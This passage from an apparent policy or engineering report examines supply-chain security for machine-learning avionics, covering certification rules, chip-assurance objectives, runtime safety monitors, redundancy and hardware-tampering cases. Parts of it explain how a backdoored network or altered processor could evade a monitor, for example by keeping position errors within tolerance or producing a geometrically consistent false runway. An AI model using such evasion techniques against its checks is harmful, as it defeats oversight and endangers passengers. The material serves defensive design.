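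More severe effects require more evidence that the protection works, up to security assurance level 3. Some of this evidence comes from refutation, in which testers try to defeat the protection as attackers would. For the landing computer, they might load an unsigned file, an old file with a valid signature, or a file altered after the computer checked it.

The process leaves a large gap in supply chain security. AIA points out that DO-356A sets objectives for the product's design but doesn't require the company to secure the computers its engineers use to design it. An attacker who got into those computers could alter the landing software before the company signed it, and the landing computer would accept the altered file because its signature would be valid. AIA also found no agreed method for auditing compliance with DO-356A, so two customers could reach different conclusions about the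 same supplier.

### The unfinished American rule

The US has imposed similar requirements one aircraft at a time. Starting with the Boeing 787, the FAA has used special conditions, which are extra rules for design features that its general rules don't adequately cover. The applicant submits a risk assessment and FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, as GAO described in July 2026. The applicant then tests the protections on a prototype, using FAA-approved test plans. If the protection depends on the airline, the airline must run a security programme for the aircraft's networks.

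The FAA issued 68 of these cybersecurity conditions from 2013 to 2022. In August 2024 it proposed replacing most of them with a general rule for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. As of 1 June 2026 it had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). That day the FAA published another set, *Special Conditions* (2026), for a Boeing 757 that Honeywell was modifying. In July, GAO still described the general rule as a proposal.

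The delay probably weakens security very little, because the proposed rule mostly repeats what the special conditions already require. The FAA estimated that the rule would save the agency about $92,000 a year, mainly because its staff would no longer spend roughly 170 hours on each set of conditions. The rule would still help applicants, who could design for a known standard that closely matches EASA's. EASA's version also covers small aeroplanes and helicopters, but the FAA considers its existing rules sufficient for those.

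Neither version clearly covers a chip altered at the factory. The FAA's examples of entry points include loadable software, USB devices and airport networks, but not hardware suppliers. Its definition of an electronic interaction covers unauthorised changes to information, which seems to fit a corrupted design file but fits extra circuitry in the silicon less well. An applicant could reasonably leave hardware Trojans out of its assessment, and the FAA might well accept that.

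The 2024 law that renewed the FAA's powers goes a little further for software. GAO reports that it requires the FAA to set a process and timeline for regularly screening aircraft software for signs of compromise. The FAA has also proposed a security rule for makers of drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. According to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*, these companies would have to protect their equipment, systems and networks from the same kind of unauthorised interaction.

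### What an applicant must show about a bought chip

Separate standards cover mistakes in hardware. Under DO-254 (ED-80 in Europe), a company writes down what its hardware must do, designs it in stages, checks each stage and controls every change. This works well for an FPGA design that the company writes itself, but less well for a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) processor, because another company did that work years ago and kept the records.

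EASA's *AMC 20-152A* (2020) and its FAA counterpart therefore add objectives for COTS chips. They apply to hardware at design assurance levels A to C, and a landing computer would normally be at level A. In simplified form, the eight objectives are:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| COTS-1 | Decide which chips are complex and list them |
| COTS-2 | Manage how it selects, qualifies and tracks chips, and obtain manuals, defect lists and change notices |
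| COTS-3 | Justify any use outside the data sheet's limits |
| COTS-4 | Provide evidence for built-in microcode that the chip maker hasn't qualified or the applicant has changed |
| COTS-5 | Assess known defects and verify the workarounds |
| COTS-6 | Identify how the chip can fail, including common-cause failures, and tell the safety engineers |
| COTS-7 | Define and verify how it uses the chip; at levels A and B, show that unused functions can't disturb the used ones |
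| COTS-8 | At levels A and B, protect against accidental changes to critical settings |

All eight fall on the applicant. None requires the chip maker to open its design files, which is why the applicant can use a COTS chip at all. According to research for the FAA, development data for such parts remain proprietary, so reviewers can't examine them as closely as the hardware standards expect.

Two of the objectives come close to covering tampering. COTS-7 would catch an undocumented debugging circuit if the applicant knew it existed, but the applicant is unlikely to know about a function that an attacker has hidden. COTS-8 concerns accidental changes, such as radiation flipping a bit in a configuration register. The same check might also detect a crude attack on that register, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who could change the check too.

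COTS-2 is useful for a more ordinary reason. IEC (2018) sets out how avionics companies should manage electronic components, and its current edition includes guidance on analysing the defects that chip makers report. A company that does this carefully will know about many weaknesses before an attacker can use them, and will be less likely to miss a chip maker's move to a different factory.

### Part-IS and the companies behind the product

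Part-IS, a set of EU rules on information security in aviation, covers the development computers that DO-356A leaves out. It became binding on organisations that design and produce aircraft in October 2025, and on airlines, maintenance companies and most other approved aviation organisations on 22 February 2026. Each organisation must run a management system for finding and reducing security risks that could affect flight safety, and for detecting and reporting incidents. It must also consider the risks that it and its partners create for each other.

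At EASA's *Part-IS Implementation Workshop 2025* (2025), the agency's cybersecurity specialist Jean-Paul Moreaux insisted that Part-IS is a safety regulation. It requires companies to consider deliberate interference as a cause of accidents, but sets no new safety targets. A company should therefore start from the accidents it already works to prevent. Lufthansa Cargo does this by asking its operations staff to list hazards, then the computers, data and outside companies involved in each. The staff decide how quickly each system must recover and pass the results to the person responsible for information security.

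As part of its security process, Secondo Mona, an Italian maker of aircraft fuel systems with about 340 employees, put its cybersecurity manager on its safety committee and added information security to its register of hazards. The most significant security problems it found in 2024 were phishing emails, misuse of internet domain names, and people calling or writing under false pretenses. This is one company's experience, but it suggests the process mostly catches ordinary fraud. Stopping a phishing email can still protect an aircraft, because a stolen password is an easy way to reach a design file.

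Part-IS applies to organisations that hold aviation approvals. A small company without an approval may still have to meet similar terms because its customer is bound by Part-IS, and attendees at the workshop heard that small firms were struggling to learn what the authorities expected. A maker of general-purpose GPUs normally holds no aviation approval either, but it can decline the customer's terms.

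### Cars, and what the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out

The EU, Japan and other places that apply UN Regulation 155 give car makers a similar duty. In the EU, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority first examines the manufacturer's security management and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then approves each vehicle type, and the manufacturer must identify and manage the risks from suppliers for that type. American car makers certify their own vehicles and face no equivalent federal rule.

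Regulation 155 is more explicit about bad parts than the FAA's proposal. Its examples of threats include hardware or software built to enable an attack, which plainly covers a hardware Trojan. The suggested remedy is weaker and amounts to good development practice and security testing with adequate coverage. Nobody knows what coverage would be adequate for a chip with billions of transistors.

Many manufacturers follow ISO/SAE 21434, a standard that shows how to divide security work between companies. A car maker and its supplier sign an agreement on who will analyse each threat, test each protection and respond to newly found flaws. The standard also allows a chip maker to develop a part before it has a customer. The chip maker writes down its assumptions, for example that the car will keep outsiders off an internal network, and the car maker later checks whether they hold.

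The car industry has more leverage over ML chip makers than aviation does, because cars are a large enough market that Nvidia and NXP have both obtained ISO/SAE 21434 certificates for their automotive engineering processes. An avionics company that buys an automotive chip can benefit from security work it could not have demanded itself. But it has to recheck the assumptions behind that work, because an aircraft has different networks and stays in service longer. The certificate also may not cover a similar chip that the same company sells for data centres.

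The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets general security rules for products with digital elements. It exempts products certified under EU aviation law and vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules, because those industries have their own requirements. It also exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security. Most ground robots and small drones without aviation certification are not exempt.

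A general-purpose processor sold separately in the EU is a product in its own right, so its maker will have duties under the act even if the chip ends up in an exempt aircraft. From December 2027 the maker will have to assess security risks, choose third-party components carefully, draw up an SBOM and fix flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began in September 2026.

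| Rules | Who answers to the authority | Do they bind a maker of general-purpose chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Company applying for approval | Only through contracts |
| Part-IS | Approved aviation organisations | Only through contracts |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturer | Only through contracts |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Company selling the product in the EU | Yes, if it sells the chip there |

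Although the act exempts aircraft, it may therefore do more to secure an aircraft's processor than some of the aviation rules do. But makers of many products can assess their own compliance, and five years of support is short for a computer that may stay in service for thirty years.

### Where the chain breaks

AIA divides suppliers into those that work mainly in aviation and those that don't. Aviation suppliers have good reasons to accept security terms because they depend on their customers and approvals. Companies that mainly serve other markets may see an aviation audit as a cost with no matching revenue, and refuse it. Open-source software may have no company behind it to agree to security terms.

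Most makers of ML processors are outside the aviation industry, and a buyer ordering a few hundred landing computers has almost no bargaining power with them. Even when an aerospace company designs an ASIC, AIA counts only the design as aviation work if a commercial foundry makes the chip.

When a COTS supplier won't follow aviation standards, AIA advises the buyer to collect whatever evidence the supplier has produced for its own industry. The buyer should compare that evidence with the aviation standard and find another way to cover each difference. An automotive security certificate would be a good start. The evidence will probably cover known flaws and development methods fairly well but include little about the foundry or the licensed blocks.

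Parts from legitimate sources can also have functions that the buyer doesn't know about or want. The trade group AIA discusses these separately from counterfeits, because buying from the right company doesn't prevent them. It wants standards for monitoring the reputation of suppliers that engineers can't audit, and for building protection around devices they don't fully understand or trust. By recommending this, AIA concedes that contracts alone won't control every part.

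Even willing suppliers can weaken a requirement as they pass it on. If each company has a 90 percent chance of passing it on completely, and companies behave independently, the requirement has about a 66 percent chance of staying intact through four handovers. Nobody has measured the real rate. Each company usually has contracts only with its direct suppliers and customers, so an aircraft maker may not know the name of the firm that dropped the requirement.

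### Shared audits and factory security

Auditing is expensive partly because customers repeat each other's work. If 40 customers each audit the same 300 suppliers, they carry out 12,000 audits, but they would need only 300 if they all accepted one independent audit of each supplier. AIA proposes such a scheme, modelled on the shared audits that aerospace companies already use for quality. Each supplier would report how well it protects its various machines and networks, and which products depend on them. A customer could then check the certificate and spend its time on the part it is buying.

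AIA recommends that factories follow IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. It grades protection from level 1, against accidental or casual misuse, to level 4, against skilled attackers with extensive resources. AIA would base the level on how critical the part is. A supplier would need to know only that its board was for a level A function, not how the aircraft worked. Many factories have machines too old to meet the standard, and AIA accepts that replacing them all at once would cost too much.

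Chip makers have begun to write standards of their own. In 2022 SEMI, the industry's trade association, published SEMI E187, which sets security requirements for new factory equipment, including its operating system and network connections. SEMI E188 covers how to keep malware out when suppliers install or service machines, which is how malware got into TSMC's factories in 2018. In February 2025 NIST published a draft of a voluntary guide that applies its general cybersecurity framework to chip factories, their equipment and their companies' office networks.

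These standards are more likely to reach a foundry than an aviation contract is, because chip makers lose a lot of money when a factory stops. That motive also limits the standards, which are best at preventing outsiders from halting production or stealing designs. The panel that reviewed the Pentagon's approach in 2023 thought tampering was much more likely during design and packaging than in the foundry, so securing the foundry's machines may protect the stage that needs it least. Securing the office networks where engineers keep design files looks more valuable.

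### Lists of parts and signed files

The US Commerce Department's 2021 minimum for a software bill of materials (SBOM) includes each component's supplier, name, version and relationship to other components. An airline with good SBOMs might need only an afternoon to find every computer affected by a new flaw, rather than having to write to its suppliers, who write to theirs.

A flaw in an airborne system can remain after it is found. AIA notes that companies generally can't afford to patch these systems regularly or at short notice, because each change needs checking. AIA also wants an aviation version of the common scoring system for flaws, because a score designed for office computers can be a very poor measure of the danger to an aircraft.

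The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a similar framework for listing hardware components. A hardware list can show that a board contains a chip from a company that customers no longer trust, but not that someone altered the chip, because a genuine processor and the same model with a Trojan have identical entries. Suppliers can also list only the components they know about, and chip makers seldom reveal which licensed design blocks they used.

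Software allows a stronger check. A company can calculate a cryptographic hash of a file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign the hash. Everyone who handles the file can then verify that it hasn't changed. Airlines already use industry standards for signing software and sending it to aircraft electronically. But signing protects a file only from changes made afterward. AIA warns that anyone who gained control of the system that stores a company's designs could change them undetected.

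One remedy is an independent rebuild, which NSA also suggests for FPGA configuration files. If two teams build the software from the same reviewed source code on separate computers and the hashes match, an attacker could have tampered with the software only by corrupting both computers in the same way or getting a change past the reviewers. Chip buyers have no equivalent, since they can't ask a second foundry to make an identical processor and compare the two.

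### Standards for trained models

Some suppliers of a neural network, such as the university that posted the starting weights online or the volunteers who labelled the pictures, have no contract with anyone, so nobody will audit them.

The main aviation group on machine learning is a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, known as G-34/WG-114. In 2021 it published a review of whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning, and set out what a new one would need. It has since worked on a development standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which covers networks that finish learning before they enter service. The standard's approach is to control the training data, describe the trained model precisely, and check that the version in the aircraft matches the description.

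The records would make some attacks harder, although neither document is mainly about security. If the developer stores a hash of every training image, nobody can swap images unnoticed between the review and the training run. If engineers compare the model in the aircraft with the trained original, they might notice weights that somebody changed during compilation. The records wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the data when the developer collected it.

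EASA addressed deliberate attacks more directly in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The agency asks applicants to identify the security risks that machine learning adds to the system and its data, reduce them, and verify that the protection works. This fits the existing security process because applicants can treat the image supplier or the source of the weights as another route for an attacker. But EASA leaves applicants to make the difficult decision of how much evidence is enough for data from an unknown source.

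Some SBOM formats can now also list models and datasets, and an open-source security group released a specification for signing models in April 2025. With a signature, the landing computer's developer could verify that the weights came from the university, but not that the university had trained them on clean images.

### Evidence about the supplier and evidence about the part

Critics object that security paperwork describes the supplier, not the part. A company could pass every audit and still ship one altered chip with the same certificates as the unaltered ones. Another complaint, from AIA, is that when standards have no easily measurable goals, companies and auditors end up counting security controls instead of checking whether they work.

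Supporters can answer that aviation already relies on process evidence, because testing can't establish the level of safety that aircraft need. The usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours, and a single computer would have to run for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many. Engineers therefore trust flight software largely because of how a company wrote and reviewed it, and airliners have an excellent safety record. AIA similarly argues that testing every logic unit and connection in every processor would take "incomprehensible resources", so buyers have to establish trust in the people who made the chips.

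This is a good reply for mistakes but a weaker one for sabotage, because a saboteur can read the audit checklist and work around it. The aviation industry also learns from its errors, since a faulty process eventually causes failures that investigators can trace. A Trojan causes no failures until someone triggers it, so until then investigators have no failures to distinguish a process that let it through from one that kept it out.

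Process rules therefore deserve the most credit where they clearly make an attack harder. It is much harder for an engineer to hide logic in the landing computer's FPGA if a colleague must review every change and nobody can edit the stored design alone. The same rules do little if the managers are complicit or a government orders them to cooperate, or if a processor's maker never agreed to follow the rules. For off-the-shelf parts that cause concern, SAE International's *Methods to Address Specific Issues Related to COTS Electronic Components* includes among its remedies changing the avionics so that they still work if the part fails.

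## The case for designing the vehicle to survive a bad part

Supporters of resilient design start the whole design by assuming that some part will be bad, rather than treating changes to the avionics as a last resort when a processor is suspect. They expect a few bad parts to get past every buyer, inspector and auditor, so they don't want an aircraft's safety to depend on any single part.

Controlling origin, verifying parts and auditing suppliers make a vehicle less likely to contain a bad part, while resilient design makes a bad part less likely to cause an accident. If one landing computer in 1,000 contains an altered chip, and the rest of the aircraft can cope with 99 percent of those chips, one aircraft in 100,000 remains in danger. The manufacturer can get this benefit without the chip maker's design files. Resilient design is useful even if nobody tampers with the parts, because much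 the same design protects against a worn-out memory chip or a neural network that misreads a wet runway.

Lockheed Martin's *The Fundamentals of Secure Aviation Design* (2025), a guidebook for the aerospace industry, gives cyber-resilient design four aims: to prevent attacks, mitigate their effects, recover from them and adapt afterwards. Its list of common fallacies includes the belief that an aircraft is safe because it has no connection to outside networks. That belief is especially misleading for supply-chain attacks, because the bad part is already on board.

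### Keeping the ML processor away from the controls

In the camera-guided landing system, the ML processor needs to send the autopilot only a few numbers, such as the aircraft's height and its distance from the centreline. The avionics company can therefore give it a link that carries only messages of a fixed length at a fixed rate, so the processor can't write to the autopilot's memory or load software into it. The processor should also have its own power supply, so that a short circuit in it doesn't shut down the autopilot too. A malicious processor can still send false numbers, and other parts of the system have to catch those.

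Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a compact version of this separation. They ran a neural network under Linux and the safety functions in a more protected environment, kept apart by a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer's resources. They distrusted the network's side because neural networks sometimes give wrong answers, for example on objects unlike those in their training data. The software that runs them also draws on large third-party libraries that attackers can target, and GPUs are fast on average but sometimes produce results late. When the network went wrong, a simpler controller took over. The arrangement worked on a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover.

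However, both sides ran on the same AMD SoC. A hypervisor relies on the chip's circuits to keep the two sides separate, so a Trojan in those circuits could let one side alter the other. Nesti and colleagues chose one chip because separate computers add size, weight and power consumption. That is a good reason on a small drone, but an airliner has room for a second board.

Separation also tends to weaken during an aircraft's life. Blecken, Hintze and God write in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* that aircraft makers traditionally kept safety-critical systems physically and logically apart. Airlines now want equipment that reports its own condition, even the motors in business-class seats. Each new connection may give an attacker another route, so someone has to recheck the separation whenever the airline adds one.

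### A simple monitor and a proven fallback

Run-time assurance is a way to use a function that nobody can fully verify. A simple monitor watches the function or the vehicle, and hands control to a proven alternative when the vehicle approaches a limit. The main aviation standard is F3269, or ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). On the landing system, its components would do the following:

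| Component | Job in the landing system |
|---|---|
| Complex function | Estimates the aircraft's position from the camera images |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for gaps and contradictions |
| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's path with fixed limits |
| Switch | Disconnects the camera guidance when the monitor orders it |
| Recovery function | Flies a standard climb away from the runway |

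The limits need a margin because a handover takes time. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 20 metres of the centreline, and bad guidance is pushing it sideways at 2 metres per second. If the monitor takes half a second to react and the autopilot takes two more to stop the drift, the aircraft can move another 5 metres. The monitor's limit therefore has to be set at 15 metres.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the current edition of the standard. The monitor, switch and recovery function need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. For a landing computer that is normally level A, so these components can't run on a chip as hard to examine as the ML processor. In every situation where the system operates, a monitor must be able to detect the problem and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe.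 If either is missing, the designers must add it or rule out that situation.

This is fairly easy 300 metres above the ground, where the aircraft can climb away, but much harder after touchdown, once the engines are in reverse. Paul and colleagues' runway system steers the aircraft at that point, so its fallback would have to be a pilot or some way of steering that doesn't use the cameras.

The standard appeals to companies with supply problems because it allows commercial off-the-shelf hardware for the complex function, including automotive parts whose makers can't show that they followed aviation's development standards. It is also meant to let companies upgrade that function after certification with little change to the approval, which would help when a chip maker discontinues an ML processor. But ASTM wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft, and it doesn't cover the integration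 of hardware and software, so engineers have to decide separately whether the monitor may share a chip with the function it checks.

NASA has tested the idea on small drones. Ancel et al. (2022) call for an independent monitor that is simpler than the commercial off-the-shelf autopilot it watches and has a higher assurance level. Ancel et al. (2024) describe a flight-test system that runs independently of the autopilot and can carry out an emergency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

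A monitor can also take control gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that continuously calculates how much margin an aircraft has left to return to normal flight without breaking a limit, and mixes more of the recovery manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as that margin shrinks. The software was tested with a human pilot in a modified F-16 over five flights in September 2024. The 14 test scenarios set limits on altitude, g-force and the area the aircraft could enter. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot tried to break them.

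A pilot who tries to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a malicious processor that sends bad commands. But this pilot couldn't falsify the altitude readings that the software used, whereas an altered chip that supplies data to the monitor could, so the monitor needs its own sensors.

### Checking the camera against other evidence

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a design for a landing system that tests its neural network's output in several ways. The system checks the network's confidence score and whether the reported runway has a possible shape. It then compares the resulting position with estimates from satellite navigation, inertial navigation and the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft with radio beams from the ground.

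*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes the geometric check in detail. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates its uncertainty about each. Software then calculates the aircraft position that best fits those corners, and where the corners should appear from that position. If the differences are too large for the estimated uncertainty, the software rejects the result. In the main test, the researchers misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The check clearly separated these cases from normal ones, because no real aircraft position could produce such an image.

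The check works less well when the errors in the four corners are correlated, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss the fault altogether if the correlation is perfect. An attacker could exploit this by moving all four corners to where they would appear from 30 metres further left, producing a geometrically perfect runway seen from the wrong place. The check is therefore much better at detecting mistakes than careful deception.

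Satellite navigation would reveal an error of 30 metres, but an altered processor could keep its error just inside the monitor's tolerance. Suppose the monitor ignores differences of less than 10 metres, and the processor moves the aircraft 9 metres sideways. If the runway is 30 metres wide and the outer wheels are 4 metres from the aircraft's centreline, only 2 metres of runway remain beyond the wheels on one side. A tighter tolerance would leave more room but reject more good landings.

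Camera landing is partly intended for situations where the cameras' output is hard to check. Airbus (2026) wants the cameras to provide an additional, independent position source, partly for airports without ground equipment and for places where satellite navigation isn't available. An aircraft landing at such an airport while satellite navigation is jammed has neither of the best cross-checks. Inertial navigation can cover a short gap, but its errors grow with time. A cautious designer would then require a pilot who can see the runway, or send the aircraft elsewhere, which gives up much of the cameras' intended benefit.

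### Redundant channels and shared causes

If a landing has to continue after a failure, the aircraft needs a second channel that can take over. If each of two channels fails during a landing with probability p, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². When p is 1 in 10,000, both fail in 1 in 100 million landings.

In practice, some failures affect both channels at once. Let b be the fraction of each channel's failures that come from a shared cause. Then both fail with a probability of about:

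bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With b at 5 percent, the first term is 5 in a million and the second is about 0.009 in a million. The pair is therefore about 500 times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Both channels fail, per million landings |
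|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 50 |

Engineers call b the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a general range of 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment. It gives higher values when the channels share their environment, design or maintenance, and two identical landing computers share all three.

Adding a third identical channel barely helps if the shared causes disable all three, because the probability of losing them all stays at about 5 in a million. Lowering b from 5 to 1 percent cuts that probability by about four-fifths. The money for a third computer would therefore be better spent on making the second one different from the first.

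*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) recommends channels that use different physical measurements, technologies, signal paths or power supplies. For the landing system, that could mean a second ML processor from another company, with its own compiler and a network that another team trained on different images. Nuclear plants' experience with digital controls offers some support for this approach. According to *GURU* (2026), it suggests that the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

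Different teams can make the same mistakes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together. Two neural networks may both perform poorly in low sun on a wet runway, even if different teams trained them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different kinds of sensor can often reduce such shared weaknesses but can't eliminate them. A camera paired with a radio beam therefore probably works better than two cameras with different processors.

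The formula is too optimistic when there is an attacker, because b describes only how often accidental failures coincide. If both channels contain the same altered chip, an attacker can use a trigger to make them fail together. Using two different chips doesn't solve the problem if the attacker has corrupted the compiler that prepares the network for both, or has put a backdoor in weights that both channels use. Both channels would then report the same wrong position, and comparing them would not reveal the error. With three channels and a majority vote, the two corrupted channels would outvote the uncorrupted one.

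One could add a term, a, for the probability that an attack disables both channels during a given landing. If a were 1 in 100,000, the total would rise from 5 to 15 in a million. But a can't be estimated from failure records, and an average doesn't show the worst feature of an attack, which is its timing. Accidental failures happen to different aircraft on different days, but an attacker could wait for widespread fog, when every crew needs the system and few alternative airports are open, and disable it across the whole fleet at once.

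The parts that an attacker could use to reach both channels are also hard to list, because ML processors from rival companies may come from the same foundry or contain the same licensed design block. The designer can at least keep the monitor from sharing these parts and suppliers by running it on an older, simpler chip from a different factory, with software built without the ML compiler.

### Secure boot, roots of trust and attestation

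These protections guard against altered code rather than altered silicon. Secure boot needs a first stage that nobody can replace, called a hardware root of trust. This is usually a small block of permanent code inside the processor, or a separate security chip, with a key or hash that the manufacturer has locked in place.

When the landing computer starts, the root of trust checks the first program, and the chain of checks continues through the operating system to the drivers and the neural network's weights. The computer should also store the lowest software version it will accept, so that an attacker can't load an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

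Remote attestation lets another computer check the result. During start-up, the landing computer records a hash of each file it loads. The autopilot then sends it a random number, and the root of trust signs that number together with the hashes. The random number prevents the landing computer from replaying an old report. If the hashes differ from the approved list, the autopilot rejects camera guidance. A maintenance computer could run the same check before each flight and compare the results across the fleet.

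Attestation shares the main weakness of signatures, since neither shows that code is harmless. If a dishonest engineer at the avionics company signed a malicious update, every aircraft would accept it and attest to it correctly. The driver that disabled counterfeit FTDI chips, for example, came from FTDI itself. A hardware Trojan doesn't appear in an attestation report because it isn't a file. If the root of trust is part of the altered processor, its report may be false, which is a good reason to put the root of trust on a separate chip.

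### Short signing keys in old equipment

Many older systems check signatures with RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can factor a large number in the public key. Anyone who can read the device's firmware can usually find that number, and whoever factors it can work out the private key and sign any file as the manufacturer.

In September 2026 the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number rose from 829 bits to 862, and 16 days later to 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic, who set the second record with help from its model Claude, said that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. By the standard formula for the best-known factoring method, a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit key takes about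 a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one, so this advance doesn't threaten it.

An autonomy computer designed twenty years ago may well use a 1,024-bit key, and it may have another ten years of service ahead. If the manufacturer can change the key, it should install a longer one before somebody breaks the old one. If the key is permanent, the owner may have to replace the chip. Until then, technicians could load all software through a maintenance computer that checks a second, stronger signature. That protects the aircraft only if attackers can't reach the autonomy computer's connector another way, and Lockheed Martin lists overvaluing physical access controls as a pitfall of secure design.

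### Returning to a known state

A resilient computer also needs a way to recover from an attack or a fault. The usual method is to keep a protected copy of approved software and restart from it. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used can shut down one side of the computer and restore a trusted backup while the other side keeps running.

The landing computer cannot restart quickly enough to continue a landing. An aircraft approaching at 72 metres per second, or about 140 knots, covers more than 1.4 kilometres during a 20-second restart. The autopilot therefore has to disconnect the camera guidance and climb away first. The landing computer can restart during the climb and process a few stored images with known answers before the autopilot accepts its guidance again.

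Restarting from a protected copy removes malware that exists only in working memory, but not a Trojan in the silicon or a backdoor in the approved weights. With either of those, the landing computer would pass its test and fail again when the trigger returned. A sensible rule is to allow one restart and then leave the system off until technicians have examined it. The computer should save its logs before restarting, because investigators will otherwise have little to help them tell an attack from an ordinary fault. The protected copy also needs updating, since a five-year-old copy may bring back flaws that later updates fixed.

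### When there is no simple checker

Landing suits this method unusually well because a runway has a fixed position and shape, and an aircraft can usually abandon the landing. A self-driving car has to notice a pedestrian stepping off the pavement, whose position can't be looked up in a database. To check whether the neural network had missed a pedestrian, a monitor would have to recognise pedestrians itself, which would require another complicated perception system.

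A simpler monitor could use radar or lidar and brake for any solid object ahead. It would catch some of the network's mistakes, but it would also brake for some harmless objects, and other drivers might hit the car from behind. Designers reduce unnecessary braking by making the monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more of the dangerous behavior an altered processor could cause.

The fallback can also rely on whatever has failed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a car that brakes to a safe stop when its steering control fails. If the same cause also affects the braking control, the car can neither steer nor brake. A drone's fallback might be to land or open a parachute, but both can be dangerous over a crowd.

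Supporters can fairly answer that having no monitor would be worse, because even an imperfect one limits what a bad part can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that complete verification of realistic systems with machine learning still isn't feasible, so checks during operation are a practical complement to testing beforehand. But a monitor justifies less confidence when it checks a car's pedestrian detection than when it checks an aircraft's distance from a runway.

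Monitors also raise false alarms. If one landing in 1,000 triggers the monitor needlessly, an airline with 500 landings a day will average one unnecessary climb-away every two days. An altered processor could cause many more by sending obviously wrong positions. Each aircraft would remain safe, but the attacker might still force the airline to stop using the system.

### What is certified and flying

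Automatic landing is well established. Comoglio reports that Garmin's Autoland received its first certifications on twin-engine jets in 2026. The FAA and EASA have also certified it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop (AirPro News, *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO*, 2026). Autoland navigates mainly by satellite and doesn't use a neural network to find the runway. It is therefore evidence that a conventional fallback can land an aircraft, but not that a monitor can make a camera-based system safe enough.

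Certification of neural networks is less advanced. In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Daedalean's chief executive expected the company's system for spotting other aircraft to be the first. In June 2026, Airbus described its camera landing system as still in research and "far from commercial certification".

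EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025 and stopped taking public comments in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, so a manufacturer that wants to land an aircraft with no pilot involved will probably have to wait for later rules.

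## How often hardware and software have been tampered with on purpose

Banning suppliers or searching chips for hidden circuits is hard to justify without evidence that people tamper with parts, whereas resilient design is useful anyway because it also guards against ordinary faults. The public record includes several proven cases of altered hardware, most of them the work of intelligence services, and many more cases of altered software, but no proven case of a Trojan built into a chip during fabrication.

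The evidence of deliberate tampering varies a lot in strength. In confirmed cases, investigators have the altered product, or the attackers have described what they did. In disputed cases, somebody has made a specific allegation and the people involved deny it. In possible cases, somebody has found a feature that an attacker could use, but nobody has shown that an attacker put it there.

### Confirmed cases in hardware

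On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, a Reuters investigation in The Times of Israel. Reuters saw photographs of a dismantled battery pack with a thin, six-gram sheet of plastic explosive between its two cells. A Lebanese source said that a strip of flammable material served as the detonator. The strip contained no metal, so X-rays didn't show it. Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners when they arrived and found nothing suspicious.

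Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, later said in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots* that Mossad had manufactured the pagers itself, under a licence from the Taiwanese brand Gold Apollo, and had used shell companies to hide its role. The tampering therefore took place during design and manufacture. Hezbollah thought it was buying a known brand from a saleswoman it had dealt with before, and she didn't know who she was working for. Fake online shops and forum posts gave the new battery a convincing history in case anyone checked.

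Hezbollah's one clue to the tampering was the pagers' battery pack, which weighed 35 grams but stored only a fraction of the energy that a pack of that weight should. Users noticed that it drained too quickly, but Hezbollah was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. A vehicle maker could apply this lesson by investigating any part that performs below its data sheet specifications, even if the part has passed a security check.

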